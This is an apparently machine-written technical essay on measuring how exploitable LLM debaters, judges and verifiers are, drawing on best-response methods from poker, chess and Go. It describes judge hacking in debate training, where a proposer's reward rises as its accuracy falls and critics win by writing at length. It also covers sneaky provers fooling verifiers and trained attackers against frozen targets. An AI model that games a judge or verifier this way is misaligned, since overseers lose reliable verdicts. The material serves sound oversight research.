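# Cheap approximate best responses to LLM debaters and verifiers

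## What exploitability measures, and why every attacker gives a lower bound

In game theory, exploitability measures how much a player's strategy concedes to the opponent best suited to beat it. Researchers first tested practical estimates of it on poker programs. It now also matters for large language models, because several proposals for supervising them set up a game in which one model produces an answer, a second model attacks or checks it, and the outcome determines the training rewards. A trained player may withstand every opponent it faced in training and still lose badly to a new one.

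Playing an LLM debater or verifier against the best possible opponent would show how weak it is. Nobody can compute that opponent for free-text games, so researchers build a substitute and record its score. The rules of the game and a few definitions determine what we can conclude from that score.

### Debate, and the prover and verifier game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by self-play, where copies of a system compete with each other. Two agents take turns making short statements about a question, then a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. The method is meant for tasks too complicated for a human to judge directly.

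Recent experiments often give the two debaters different roles and replace the human judge with a model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems as both proposer and critic. The proposer writes a solution, and the critic argues that it is wrong. A weaker judge model with fixed weights reads both texts and votes eight times on whether the proposer's final answer is right. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is the remainder, so if six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Because the two rewards always add up to 1, the game is constant-sum and strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game.

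*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil et al., 2021) introduced a related game, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited but trusted verifier of an answer, whether or not it is correct. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) applied the game to language models solving grade-school mathematics. A "helpful" prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that it accepts. The verifier is a smaller model that learns from known answers to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A successful verifier has completeness (it accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions) and soundness (it rejects every incorrect solution).

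The judge in a debate and the verifier in this second game have similar roles, but only the verifier is a player, with its own objective that it is trained towards. The debate judge just converts texts into payoffs.

### Best responses and the value of a game

A strategy is a rule for choosing what to write in each situation, possibly at random. W(p, c) is the share of verdicts that proposer p wins against critic c, averaged over problems. A best response to c is a proposer strategy that maximizes W with c fixed, and a best response to p is a critic strategy that minimizes W with p fixed.

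Two-player constant-sum games also have a value, v. A proposer who plays optimally averages at least v against any critic, and a critic who plays optimally holds any proposer to an average of at most v. The exploitability of a critic c is the amount by which a best response to it exceeds v, which is the largest attainable W(p, c) minus v.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. Row picks Top or Bottom, and Column picks Left or Right. Column earns 2u for a mismatch and u for a match, where Top matches Left and u is a base prize. If Row picks Top half the time, as correct play requires, Column averages 1.5u whatever it does. Foster had six language models play Row and reason before answering. When the prize for matching on Top was eight times the base prize, they chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies. Column's best response is to play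 Right every time. Against a model that picks Top 95 percent of the time, this earns 0.95 × 2u + 0.05 × u = 1.95u, so the model's exploitability is 0.45u per game.

The same experiment shows why the definition must specify what the attacker is allowed to know. When that prize was only twice the base, Gemma 4 chose the action listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 of its replies as Row. Foster had balanced the listing order, so Gemma 4 chose Top exactly half the time. An opponent who doesn't know the order faces a fifty-fifty split and gains nothing, while one who knows it earns 2u in every game.

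A legal strategy uses only the information and moves that the rules allow. In the debates of Kenton and colleagues, critiques have a word limit, and the critic sees the proposer's written solution but never its private reasoning. An attacker that read the private reasoning would be playing a different game. Rules can also give the attacker extra information. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) gives the sneaky player the true answer, so it can avoid that answer without solving the problem.

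### Freezing one player

When two players learn at the same time, each faces an opponent that keeps changing. If one player's policy is fixed, the game becomes an ordinary single-agent problem for the other. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) build their method on this fact in *Approximate Exploitability*.

A proposer that faces a frozen critic receives a problem and writes a solution. The critic's reply is then a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the problem and the solution, and the judge's votes are another draw of the same kind. Because neither the critic nor the judge adapts, together they act as a noisy scoring function, and the proposer's task is to find the text with the highest average score. A critic that faces a frozen proposer has the same task, except that it receives a solution along with the problem. If the rules add a rebuttal, the proposer acts twice,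 with a random event in between. Reinforcement learning, search or a person writing prompts can handle any of these cases. Where one model plays both roles, as in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, freezing the opponent means using a saved copy of the model as the opponent.

The single-agent problem is still enormous. Computing an exact best response requires traversing the whole game tree, which Timbers and colleagues consider hopeless for a poker variant with about 10^160 decision points. A critique of 150 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could take 10^600 forms, too many for any procedure to check even though most are gibberish.

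### The lower bound and the shortfall

By definition, a best response scores at least as well as any other legal strategy. So if some attacker wins 62% of verdicts against a frozen critic, a best response wins at least 62%. This bound is valid whether the attacker came from a month of training or a single hand-written prompt, and a higher bound is more informative.

The shortfall is the best response's score minus the attacker's score. It is never negative, and outside small games nobody knows its size. Exploitability equals the shortfall plus the attacker's measured gain over the value of the game.

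Training an attacker can therefore show that an agent is exploitable, but not that it is unexploitable. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which attackers trained against the strongest agents from several two-player training methods eventually won more than half their games against every one. In a game that favors neither player, this proves that none of the agents was playing an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating. The text's further claim that the agents were not even close to equilibrium depends on the margin of victory, because a win rate of 51% would establish only a small flaw.

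Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes neural networks trained to exploit saved copies of Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Against the more advanced copies, the attackers' reward fell to about 0.25 units a round. Solly may well have become harder to exploit, but the reward would also have fallen if the more advanced copies had equally large weaknesses that were harder for this kind of network to find. The paper treats its figure as a lower bound on exploitability.

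The bound also applies to expected scores, which an experiment can only estimate from a sample. If an attacker wins 62 of 100 debates, the standard error is about five percentage points, so its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from the low fifties to the low seventies. Using the same judge scores to choose the attacker and to measure it biases the estimate upward.

### Adding up both sides

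Computing exploitability as defined above requires the value of the game, which nobody knows for a debate judged by a language model. NashConv avoids this problem by adding up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other keeps the same strategy.

Suppose the current proposer wins 53% of debates against the current critic. The best proposer anyone has found wins 62% against that critic, a gain of 9 points. The best critic anyone has found wins 55% against the current proposer, where the current critic wins 47%, a gain of 8 points. NashConv is at least 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17. The 53% turns out not to matter, because it raises one gain by exactly as much as it lowers the other, and the sum reduces to

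0.62 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.17.

The critic concedes at least 0.62 − v and the proposer at least 0.55 − (1 − v). The value v cancels in the same way when these are added, leaving 0.17. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues give the general formula in *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for research on games, as the sum of the two best-response payoffs minus the constant that the players' payoffs sum to, which is one for win rates.

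The sum does not determine how much of the exploitability is the critic's and how much is the proposer's. If v is 0.50, the lower bounds are 0.12 for the critic and 0.05 for the proposer, but if v is 0.58, they are 0.04 and 0.13. Exact best responses with these scores would confine v to the range from 0.45 to 0.62, but approximate ones do not confine it even that much. Two weak attackers can also give a useless bound. If they score 0.48 and 0.45, the bound is 0.48 + 0.45 − 1 = −0.07, which adds no information because NashConv is never negative.

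Papers define exploitability differently, which can cause mistakes. *OpenSpiel* and Timbers and colleagues define it as NashConv divided by the number of players, which here gives 0.085. *ApproxED* (2023) uses exploitability and NashConv as synonyms, which gives 0.17. Neither figure is the exploitability of a single frozen debater. Subtracting one is also valid only for vote shares. Kenton and colleagues deduct reward for overlong critiques and badly formatted output, so the two players' rewards no longer add up to one.

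### Win rates and wrong verdicts

Beating a frozen debater means winning more verdicts against it, with the judge treated as part of the rules. Some experiments have no second debater. In the baseline of Kenton and colleagues, the proposer submits its solution straight to the judge and trains to win votes. Because the proposer simply maximises a fixed reward, there is no equilibrium or NashConv, but the reward it achieves is still a lower bound on the highest reward attainable.

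Neither kind of success shows by itself that the judge made more mistakes. Suppose the proposer's win rate on 100 problems rises from 50% to 62%. The proposer may now solve 62 of them, and the judge accepts exactly those answers. Or it may solve only 40, and the judge accepts those along with 22 wrong answers. Only the second case involves judge hacking, which means winning through the judge's errors. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing the correct answers.

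Both patterns occur in practice. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) sampled many solutions per problem from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and shifted selection towards those that a weaker judge scored highest. The proposer's win rate rose on both LiveCodeBench programming problems and ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles, but its accuracy fell on the programming problems and rose by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles. The samples were small (ten questions for LiveCodeBench), but they are enough to show that an error rate cannot be inferred from a win rate. In the baseline of Kenton and colleagues, the harmful pattern developed over a training run, with reward rising while the proposer's accuracy and the match between verdicts and truth both fell.

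A NashConv of zero doesn't rule out a bad judge either. In preliminary runs without word limits, Kenton and colleagues saw the critic win on almost all prompts by writing at length. In the extreme case, the judge always sides with a long critique. A critic that writes long critiques then wins 100% of verdicts, and no proposer can improve on 0%, so NashConv is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Neither player is exploitable, even though the verdicts carry no information about the mathematics.

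For a verifier, we measure the error rate directly, as the rate at which it accepts incorrect solutions from an attacker, the sneaky prover. A perfect verifier would have a rate of zero, and the rate any attacker achieves is a lower bound on the worst case. Subtracting one does not apply here, because the helpful prover and the verifier gain together, so the game is not constant-sum. A verifier that rejects everything also has a rate of zero, so the error rate means little without the rate at which the verifier accepts correct solutions.

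### Two references for a bound

So far, "best response" has meant the best of all legal strategies, including texts that no model would ever produce. This definition is too demanding for some purposes. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. But it is harder to learn to beat the strong program.

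A second reference is therefore the best score that training could plausibly reach from a given kind of starting model on a realistic budget. Kirchner and colleagues in effect use both references. Their theorem, which ties soundness to an equilibrium of the game, assumes that the prover can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. Their working definition of soundness covers only adversaries from the helpful prover's model family, and in their experiments the verifier only has to withstand attacks produced with limited optimisation.

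The choice of reference affects what we can conclude from an attacker's score. Every legal attacker gives a lower bound if the reference is the best of all strategies. If the reference is the best strategy that training could reach, an attacker gives a lower bound only if training could have produced it or something that scores as well. An exhaustive search might find a bizarre string that fools the judge but that no training run would ever produce, and its score could exceed the best that training could reach. Someone worried about a determined adversary should still count that string, but it may be irrelevant to predicting how a debate training run will develop.

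The shortfall also depends on the reference. Suppose a low-compute attacker wins 62% against a frozen critic, a long training run would reach 70%, and the best possible text would win 95%. The attacker falls 8 points short of the training run and 33 points short of the best possible text.

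## What cheap attackers missed in poker, chess and Go

Measuring how far an attacker falls short requires an exact best response for comparison. Two-player Texas hold'em is one of the few large games where researchers have had both an attacker and an exact best response. Each player receives two private cards, five public cards appear over four betting rounds, and at each turn a player folds, calls or raises. Computers can find exact best responses in limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every raise, but not in no-limit hold'em, where a player may bet any number of chips.

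Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mBB/h), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mBB/h on average, because the forced bets cost one big blind in one seat and half a big blind in the other. A program that loses more than 750 mBB/h to an opponent would therefore have done better by folding every hand.

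### Exact best responses in limit hold'em

The textbook method for finding a best response visits every state of the game. Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10^17 states, and visiting them all at three billion a second would take ten years. The faster method in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) computes an exact best response in 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors.

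Most of the saving comes from looking up the target's probabilities once and reusing them for every hand the attacker could hold, of which there are up to 1,326 at any point in the betting. This works because the target cannot see the attacker's hand, so the probability that it would have played this way with each of its own hands is the same whatever the attacker holds. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster. Ranking hands by strength speeds up the comparisons at the end of each line of play, and treating equivalent suits as one shrinks the tree by a factor of 21.5. The remaining tree splits into 24,570 independent pieces that separate processors can solve.

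Johanson and colleagues then measured the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The programs lost between 135 and 422 mBB/h to their best responses. A strong human professional aims to win about 50 mBB/h.

The competition's own matches had revealed little of this. A rival program is about the easiest attacker to obtain, since it needs no new training. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, won 3 mBB/h from one version of a program named Hyperborean, 7 from GGValuta and 9 from PULPO. Their exact exploitabilities were 135, 237 and 399, so Rockhopper won between 2 and 3 percent of what a best response would have won. Rockhopper was exploitable for 300, more than twice as much as the Hyperborean program it narrowly beat.

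Restricting the attacker can even make a program appear to improve while it is getting worse. The full game could not be solved, so the programs played the solution to a smaller game that groups similar hands together (a card abstraction). As the solver ran, exploitability kept falling in the smaller game, but in the full game it fell quickly at first and then rose slowly. An attacker confined to the smaller game would have measured only the steady fall.

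Johanson and colleagues add that an adversary without advance knowledge of the complete strategy would be unlikely to win the full 135.

### How local best response chooses an action

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response (LBR) as a substitute for an exact best response in no-limit hold'em. LBR requires no training. It plays ordinary hands against the frozen target, and its average winnings are a lower bound on the target's exploitability. It never sees the target's cards, but it must be able to query the target's program for the probability of each action with each possible hand.

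LBR starts each hand by treating every pair of cards the target could hold as equally likely. Each time the target acts, LBR multiplies the probability of each pair by the probability that the target would take that action with that pair, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This is Bayes' rule, and the result is exact because LBR has access to the target's strategy.

On its turn, LBR estimates its chance of winning at a showdown by going through every possible combination of the remaining public cards. It then scores each available action, assuming that the target may fold to a bet but that both players otherwise check or call to the end of the hand. LBR takes the action with the highest score, or folds if no score is above zero.

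In a simplified, made-up example from the last betting round, the target's hand is strong, medium or weak, with probabilities 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. The pot holds 60 chips, and the target bets 40. It makes this bet with 90% of strong hands, 40% of medium hands and 20% of weak ones. Multiplying each hand's probability by how often the target bets with it gives 0.18, 0.12 and 0.10, which add up to 0.40. Dividing by 0.40 gives new probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, so a strong hand is more than twice as likely as it was before the bet.

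Suppose LBR's hand beats the medium and weak hands, so its chance of winning is 0.55. The pot now holds 100 chips and a call costs 40. Calling is worth

0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 40 = 37 chips.

Next LBR considers calling and raising by a further 50. Suppose the target would fold 80% of its weak hands and nothing else, which happens with probability 0.20. The hands that stay in are better on average, and LBR's chance against them drops to 0.35 / 0.80 = 0.4375. If LBR wins, it gains the 100 in the pot and the extra 50, and if it loses, it has paid 90. The raise is worth

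0.20 × 100 + 0.80 × (0.4375 × 150 − 0.5625 × 90) = 32 chips.

Against a raise of 100, suppose the target folds all its weak hands and half its medium ones. It then folds with probability 0.40, LBR's chance against the rest is only 0.25, and the raise is worth

0.40 × 100 + 0.60 × (0.25 × 200 − 0.75 × 140) = 7 chips.

Folding is worth zero, so LBR calls.

In the last round, assuming passive play leaves out only the chance that the target raises back, but in the first round it also leaves out three further rounds of betting and the information LBR could gain from them. The same weakness matters for lookahead in debates, where an attacker must also guess how the remaining turns will go.

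LBR takes little computation by the standards of game research. If it considers n bet sizes, a hand takes at most 1,326n + 1 times as much computation as an ordinary one, because LBR queries the opposing program about every possible hand for every bet. For programs that work out the end of the game for all hands at once, the factor is closer to n + 1. Against the competition programs, a batch of 1,000 hands took up to eight hours with 56 bet sizes and half an hour with only folding and calling. Each result came from 50,000 deals, with both players taking each seat, and so took at most a few days on a small cluster.

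### What local best response found and what it missed

Lisý and Bowling first tried LBR on a player that always calls, because anyone can work out the right answer. Each player has 200 big blinds. The best response waits until all five public cards are out, then bets everything if its chance of winning is above one half. It does this on half of its hands and wins three quarters of those bets, so it earns

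0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand.

LBR earned 34 when it could bet the size of the pot or all its chips in any round. It bet all its chips as soon as its chance of winning passed one half, and some of those hands became losing hands when later cards were dealt. It earned 49 when Lisý and Bowling made it check or call through the first two rounds. An attacker that could only fold or call earned nothing, even though the target is about as weak as a poker player can be.

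They then tested LBR against four strong programs from past competitions: Hyperborean 2013, Hyperborean 2014, Slumbot and Act1. The last two had finished second and third in 2016, when the top three programs beat one another by less than 24 mBB/h. Although LBR looks only one action ahead, it showed with 97.5% confidence that each of the four was exploitable for more than 3,180 mBB/h, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand.

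LBR's winnings depended heavily on a rule that Lisý and Bowling added by hand. LBR won 619 mBB/h from Hyperborean 2013 when it could choose among 56 bet sizes in every round, and 5,062 mBB/h when it had to check or call until the third round. Betting early makes the target fold before it has put much money in the pot, and LBR commits chips before it has learned much about the target's hand.

Giving LBR more options could also make it do worse. It had won 1,048 from Hyperborean 2013 when it could only fold or call in all rounds, so adding the 56 bets reduced its winnings by over 400. A true best response never does worse with an extra option, because it can ignore it, but a greedy attacker can. A low score from a greedy attacker may therefore reflect the attacker's weakness more than the target's strength.

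LBR's clearest failure came against a fifth program, which distinguished every hand instead of grouping similar ones. To keep the computation manageable, its makers solved a game with just four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and bet everything. Using only those actions, a full best response won 90 mBB/h against the program, while LBR lost 536, a shortfall of 626. The bound LBR gave was useless, since a best response never loses on average when the players alternate seats.

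But the full best response had missed far more. When Lisý and Bowling let LBR use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 mBB/h from the same program. The program had to translate any bet size missing from its strategy into one that was included, and it did this poorly. A handful of such bets were enough for LBR to win 1,849 mBB/h: the minimum bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in. An exact calculation over a narrow set of actions can therefore give a much looser bound than a crude calculation over a wide one.

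### How an uneven shortfall reverses a ranking

LBR's scores did not put the targets in the right order, as they would have if LBR had missed the same amount against every target. The table gives Lisý and Bowling's results for three versions of LBR, in mBB/h.

| Target | Fold or call only, all rounds | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 619 | 5,062 |
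| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot | 522 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 | 407 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

When the attacker can use 56 bet sizes in every round, Act1 looks the most exploitable of the four bots, losing more than three times as much as Slumbot. It looks the least exploitable when the attacker can use those bets only in the last two rounds. Sampling error cannot explain the reversal, because the 95% margins are at most 152 and, in both cases, Act1's loss differs from the closest other bot's by more than its margin.

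The late-betting results imply that the all-rounds attacker fell short by at least 4,443 mBB/h against Hyperborean 2013, 4,101 against Hyperborean 2014 and 3,000 against Slumbot, but the minimum for Act1 is only 873. It is unclear why early betting did so much less harm against Act1, partly because Lisý and Bowling did not know which bet sizes its author had used to build it.

Each late-betting score is a valid lower bound, but the order of the scores is provisional. Act1's score is 461 mBB/h lower than Slumbot's in the last column. If the late-betting attacker missed 500 mBB/h more against Act1 than against Slumbot, the true order would be reversed. Its shortfalls are unknown, and those of the all-rounds attacker differed by thousands. Head-to-head play doesn't settle the order either, since Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition.

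### An attacker that learns

LBR is limited because it looks only one action ahead and relies on a hand-written guess about the rest of the game. Timbers and colleagues' approximate best response (ABR) keeps the exact inference about hidden cards, but it searches many actions ahead and learns to estimate what a position is worth.

Before each action, ABR simulates many continuations of the game. Each simulation starts by drawing a hidden hand for the target, using probabilities from Bayes' rule. On ABR's turns, the simulation favours actions that have done well so far or have rarely been tried. On the target's turns, it draws an action from the target's frozen strategy. When it reaches a position new to the search, a neural network estimates the final result. ABR then chooses its real action according to how often the simulations took each one. After each game, training moves the network's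 estimates towards the actual result and its suggested actions towards those the simulations took most often.

This takes far more compute than LBR because it requires training. An earlier version of the paper by Timbers and colleagues reports that a run used 68 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, for a day. The version published in 2022 reports 128 chips for playing the games and another four for training the network.

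ABR came close to the exact answer in small games. In the paper's earlier version, it recovered between 86 and 99.6 percent of the exact NashConv in Leduc poker, a toy version of poker with a six-card deck, depending on the target. The published version adds small forms of the card game Goofspiel and of Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a hidden fugitive. Against rough approximations of equilibrium play in these games, ABR recovered between 94.9 and 99.9 percent. While developing the method, Timbers and colleagues found it particularly helpful to test ABR on simple poker players, such as one that always folds or always calls, because they could compare its scores with known exact values. Other attackers can be tested against known answers for the same purpose.

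In Texas hold'em, the results were less even. According to the earlier version, ABR recovered 98.9% of NashConv against a player that acts at random, while LBR recovered 64.6%. Against a player that always calls, ABR recovered only 69% and LBR recovered 99.1%. LBR does well against the caller because its assumption about future play is exactly right for that opponent.

The caption and the text of that version differ on whether the game was limit or no-limit hold'em. It is given as limit in the published version, and an independent figure confirms this. Johanson and colleagues found that a best response in limit hold'em wins 1,163 mBB/h from a player that always calls, averaged over the two seats. NashConv is the sum over both seats, which gives 2,327, close to the 2,330 that Timbers and colleagues report.

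The published version also revised ABR's scores, as the table shows in mBB/h summed over both seats.

| Target in limit hold'em | ABR | LBR | Exact NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,270 | 2,310 | 2,330 |
| Acts at random | 7,960 | 5,690 | 8,800 |

ABR now recovers 97% against the caller, up from 69%, but 90% against the random player, down from 98.9%. The targets and LBR's percentages were unchanged. A learned attacker's shortfall can evidently shift by tens of percentage points between sets of experiments, even against opponents this simple, and the shift can be seen only when the exact values are known.

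An attacker's score also depends on how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues trained ABR in Leduc poker against a player that always folds and against a rough equilibrium strategy. The two opponents' exact exploitabilities were almost identical, at 1 and 1.01. ABR needed more training to exploit the rough equilibrium strategy, so stopping early would have made that strategy look safer than always folding.

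ABR and LBR can be compared directly in no-limit hold'em against a strong target, Slumbot. With four actions available in every round, ABR won 1,259 mBB/h, while LBR won 522 and 763 when it could also act freely in all rounds. But LBR won 4,020 with the same four actions when Lisý and Bowling added one rule, that it check or call through the first two rounds. ABR could have played this way too, but didn't learn to in a large training run. It therefore won at least 2,761 less than it could have, provided that the copy of Slumbot it faced, a best-effort reconstruction made with the help of Slumbot's author, plays like the original.

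### Chess, and attackers that never start winning

Even against a chess player that moves at random, ABR reached only 90% of the score that a perfect opponent should get. The earlier version of the paper by Timbers and colleagues reports chess runs against strong targets in which the attacker never found a first win.

An attacker that has never won has no winning play to reinforce. Its score can stay flat for the whole run even if the target has a weakness that the attacker would exploit every time after finding it once. More training of the same kind may not help, and a flat curve is easily mistaken for convergence.

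Timbers and colleagues trained an approximate best response (ABR) against each of two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing itself and that searches ahead before each move. With AlphaZero at its full strength of 800 simulations a move, ABR won about 20% of games against one version and 40% against the other. The version that lost less often to ABR was the weaker player, winning only 23% of its games against the other version, so ABR and ordinary matches ranked the two in opposite orders.

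They then trained ABR on a curriculum, first against AlphaZero with a single simulation per move, then with 10, and so on up to 800, keeping what it had learned at each stage. Its win rate rose to around 90%. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, a separate study of attacks on Go programs, interprets the same experiment differently, as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 simulations. On either reading, the attackers that started against the full-strength program had missed at least 25 percentage points of achievable win rate. Their scores of 20% and 40% may reflect how easy each version's weakness was to find rather than how weak each version was.

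### Beating a superhuman Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) attacked a harder target, KataGo, which was the strongest Go program available to the public. Professionals and enthusiasts had played against KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weaknesses the paper reports. The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not read its weights. It started from random play and trained against increasingly strong versions of KataGo, first from later points in KataGo's training and then with more search.

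The first successful attacker trained for 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The attacker plays Go very badly and loses to human amateurs.

This attack was also easy to stop. Wang and colleagues added a rule that forbids KataGo from passing when that could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 of its next games. But the repaired program still had a different weakness, which they found by training a new attacker against it. The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, which KataGo wrongly judges to be safe until just before the attacker captures it.

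Training this "cyclic" attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training and over a hundred times as much as the first attacker. It won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, a setting well beyond human strength. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, though that figure comes from only 50 games.

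Simpler attacks had found little. Wang and colleagues tried several simple hand-written strategies. One won almost half its games as white against the original program, but none worked well against the repaired one. Anyone who had stopped there would have seen low scores from several different attackers and missed that a trained attacker could beat the program every game.

Reusing an attacker on a new target also takes little compute, but it can badly understate the target's weakness. Without further training, the cyclic attacker won 6.1% of games against the Go program Leela Zero and 3.5% against another, ELF OpenGo. Yet one of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games and used it to beat Leela Zero while it searched 100,000 positions per move. Other people did the same against ELF OpenGo. Both programs had the weakness, but the attacker's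 detailed way of exploiting it was tuned to KataGo's replies and did not carry over.

Attackers also transferred poorly between versions of KataGo. An attacker that beat an early version did poorly against later ones, and the attacker that beat the final version did poorly against the early one. A single attacker's scores against a model can therefore rise or fall as the model trains, even if the model's exploitability stays the same, because the attacker fits some versions better than others.

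### Defences that stopped the old attacker

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in the middle of a cyclic attack. The old attacker's win rate fell steadily, and by May 2023 it lost all 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the newer versions, and it won 47% of 400 games against a target that examined 4,096 positions per move. The weakness now took more compute to exploit, but the old attacker had lost every game mostly because it was out of date.

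In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more thorough defences would do better. They began with later versions of KataGo, which had at least twice as much of this defensive training. The original attacker never won a game against the defended program. After further training that used 8% as much compute as the defence, an attacker of the same family won 92% of its games.

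Another attacker, trained from an earlier starting point to encourage variety, found a weakness that did not involve rings. The attacker got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recovering. It won 91% of games against a KataGo that examined 512 positions per move, but was much less effective when KataGo searched more deeply. Deeper search weakened the cyclic attackers less, and one still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 positions per move. An attacker's score thus depends on how much computation the target may use, so a score at one setting cannot replace a test at another.

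Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 positions per move. That low score was a sign of the same large weakness, since a version of the attacker with further training won 78% of games at 65,536 positions per move, where the program plays at the level of top humans.

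In their most ambitious defence, they spent nine rounds training KataGo to beat the latest attacker and then training the attacker to beat the new KataGo. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. By the end, KataGo beat all the attackers from earlier rounds nearly every time, which is about the best result that cross-play against saved opponents can show.

A new attacker, trained without playing the defender's intermediate versions, won 81% of games against the final version when the defender searched 512 positions per move. Training this attacker took under 5% of the defender's training compute. When the defender searched 4,096 positions per move, the attacker's win rate levelled off at 4%. That was a plateau in one attacker's training, and it didn't show that the defence would hold against other attackers at that level of search. The last attacker from the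 arms race, which took 26% of the defender's compute, won 42% of games against a defender searching 65,536 positions per move, sixteen times as many.

The arms race also produced a misleading ranking of KataGo versions. In rounds five, six and eight, the attackers did relatively poorly against the versions they had trained to beat, so those versions looked more robust than the rest. But Tseng and colleagues found that the final attacker beat every version, even when the versions searched deeply. They concluded that the three versions were no more robust than the final version, and that the attackers in those rounds had got stuck during training.

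## Full reinforcement learning against a fixed debater or judge

Simple hand-written attacks failed against the repaired KataGo, but a trained attacker then won every game in which KataGo played without search. The equivalent attack on an LLM debater or judge keeps the target's weights fixed and uses reinforcement learning (RL) to train another LLM to win as many verdicts as possible. This attack takes more compute than any other in use, and the others are substitutes that take less.

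### What stays fixed and what earns reward

In an attack on a frozen critic, the critic and the judge keep the same weights, prompts and sampling settings throughout training. At each step, the proposer writes several solutions to each problem in a batch, and training makes the solutions that won more votes more likely. The reward doesn't depend on the correct answers. Researchers who have them use them only to measure how often the judge was wrong.

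An attack on a frozen proposer swaps the two roles, and an attack on a judge alone leaves out the opponent.

### How training groups the debates

Winning half the votes is a good result on a hard problem but a poor one on an easy problem, so algorithms such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization) sample several texts for the same prompt and compare each text's reward with the group's average. For example, if a proposer writes four solutions to one problem and they win all, half, a quarter and a quarter of the votes, the average is half. Training then reinforces the first solution, discourages the last two, and neither reinforces nor discourages the second. If all four had won the same share, the proposer would have learned nothing from them.

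When both debaters learn, each role needs its own groups for averaging rewards. The two rewards in a debate add up to one, so their average over both roles is always 0.5. If critics win 80% of the votes, comparing rewards with a shared average would favour nearly every critique and penalise nearly every solution, whatever their quality. Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent 2026 project that trained debaters from the model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each training step ran eight debates on each of 64 problems, 512 in total, with a separate group for each role on each problem. Training against a frozen opponent requires only the attacker's groups.

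When a critic is trained, all critiques in a group must also attack the same solution, because otherwise some win only by facing a bad one. Kenton and colleagues ensure this by choosing one turn of the debate at random and generating the earlier turns only once. They then sample several versions of the chosen turn, play each to the end of the debate, and update the model on that turn alone.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) use a method that needs less compute for games with many rounds. They play several complete games from the same random seed and subtract the average return of the other games from each game's return. This removes the effect of different starting conditions, but the games diverge as the players make different choices, so later turns no longer share a history.

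### When a run counts as finished

The usual rule is to train until the attacker's score stops rising on problems it has not trained on. New problems are needed because the attacker could learn tricks that work only on its training set. Kenton and colleagues found that the gap between training and validation reward was much smaller when an LLM judge gave the reward than when the reward was for correct answers. They suggest that an LLM's errors may be similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each question. When they cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the gap with the judge grew, as the reward of a proposer trained against it rose faster on the training problems and, after an initial period, more slowly on new ones.

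A flat curve shows only that this run has stopped improving. The chess attackers that never found a first win had flat curves too.

### What self-play can show about a frozen judge

Most published debate runs use self-play, so the opponent changes throughout training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) is an early example, with debates about short stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Kenton and colleagues update their single model in both roles at every training step.

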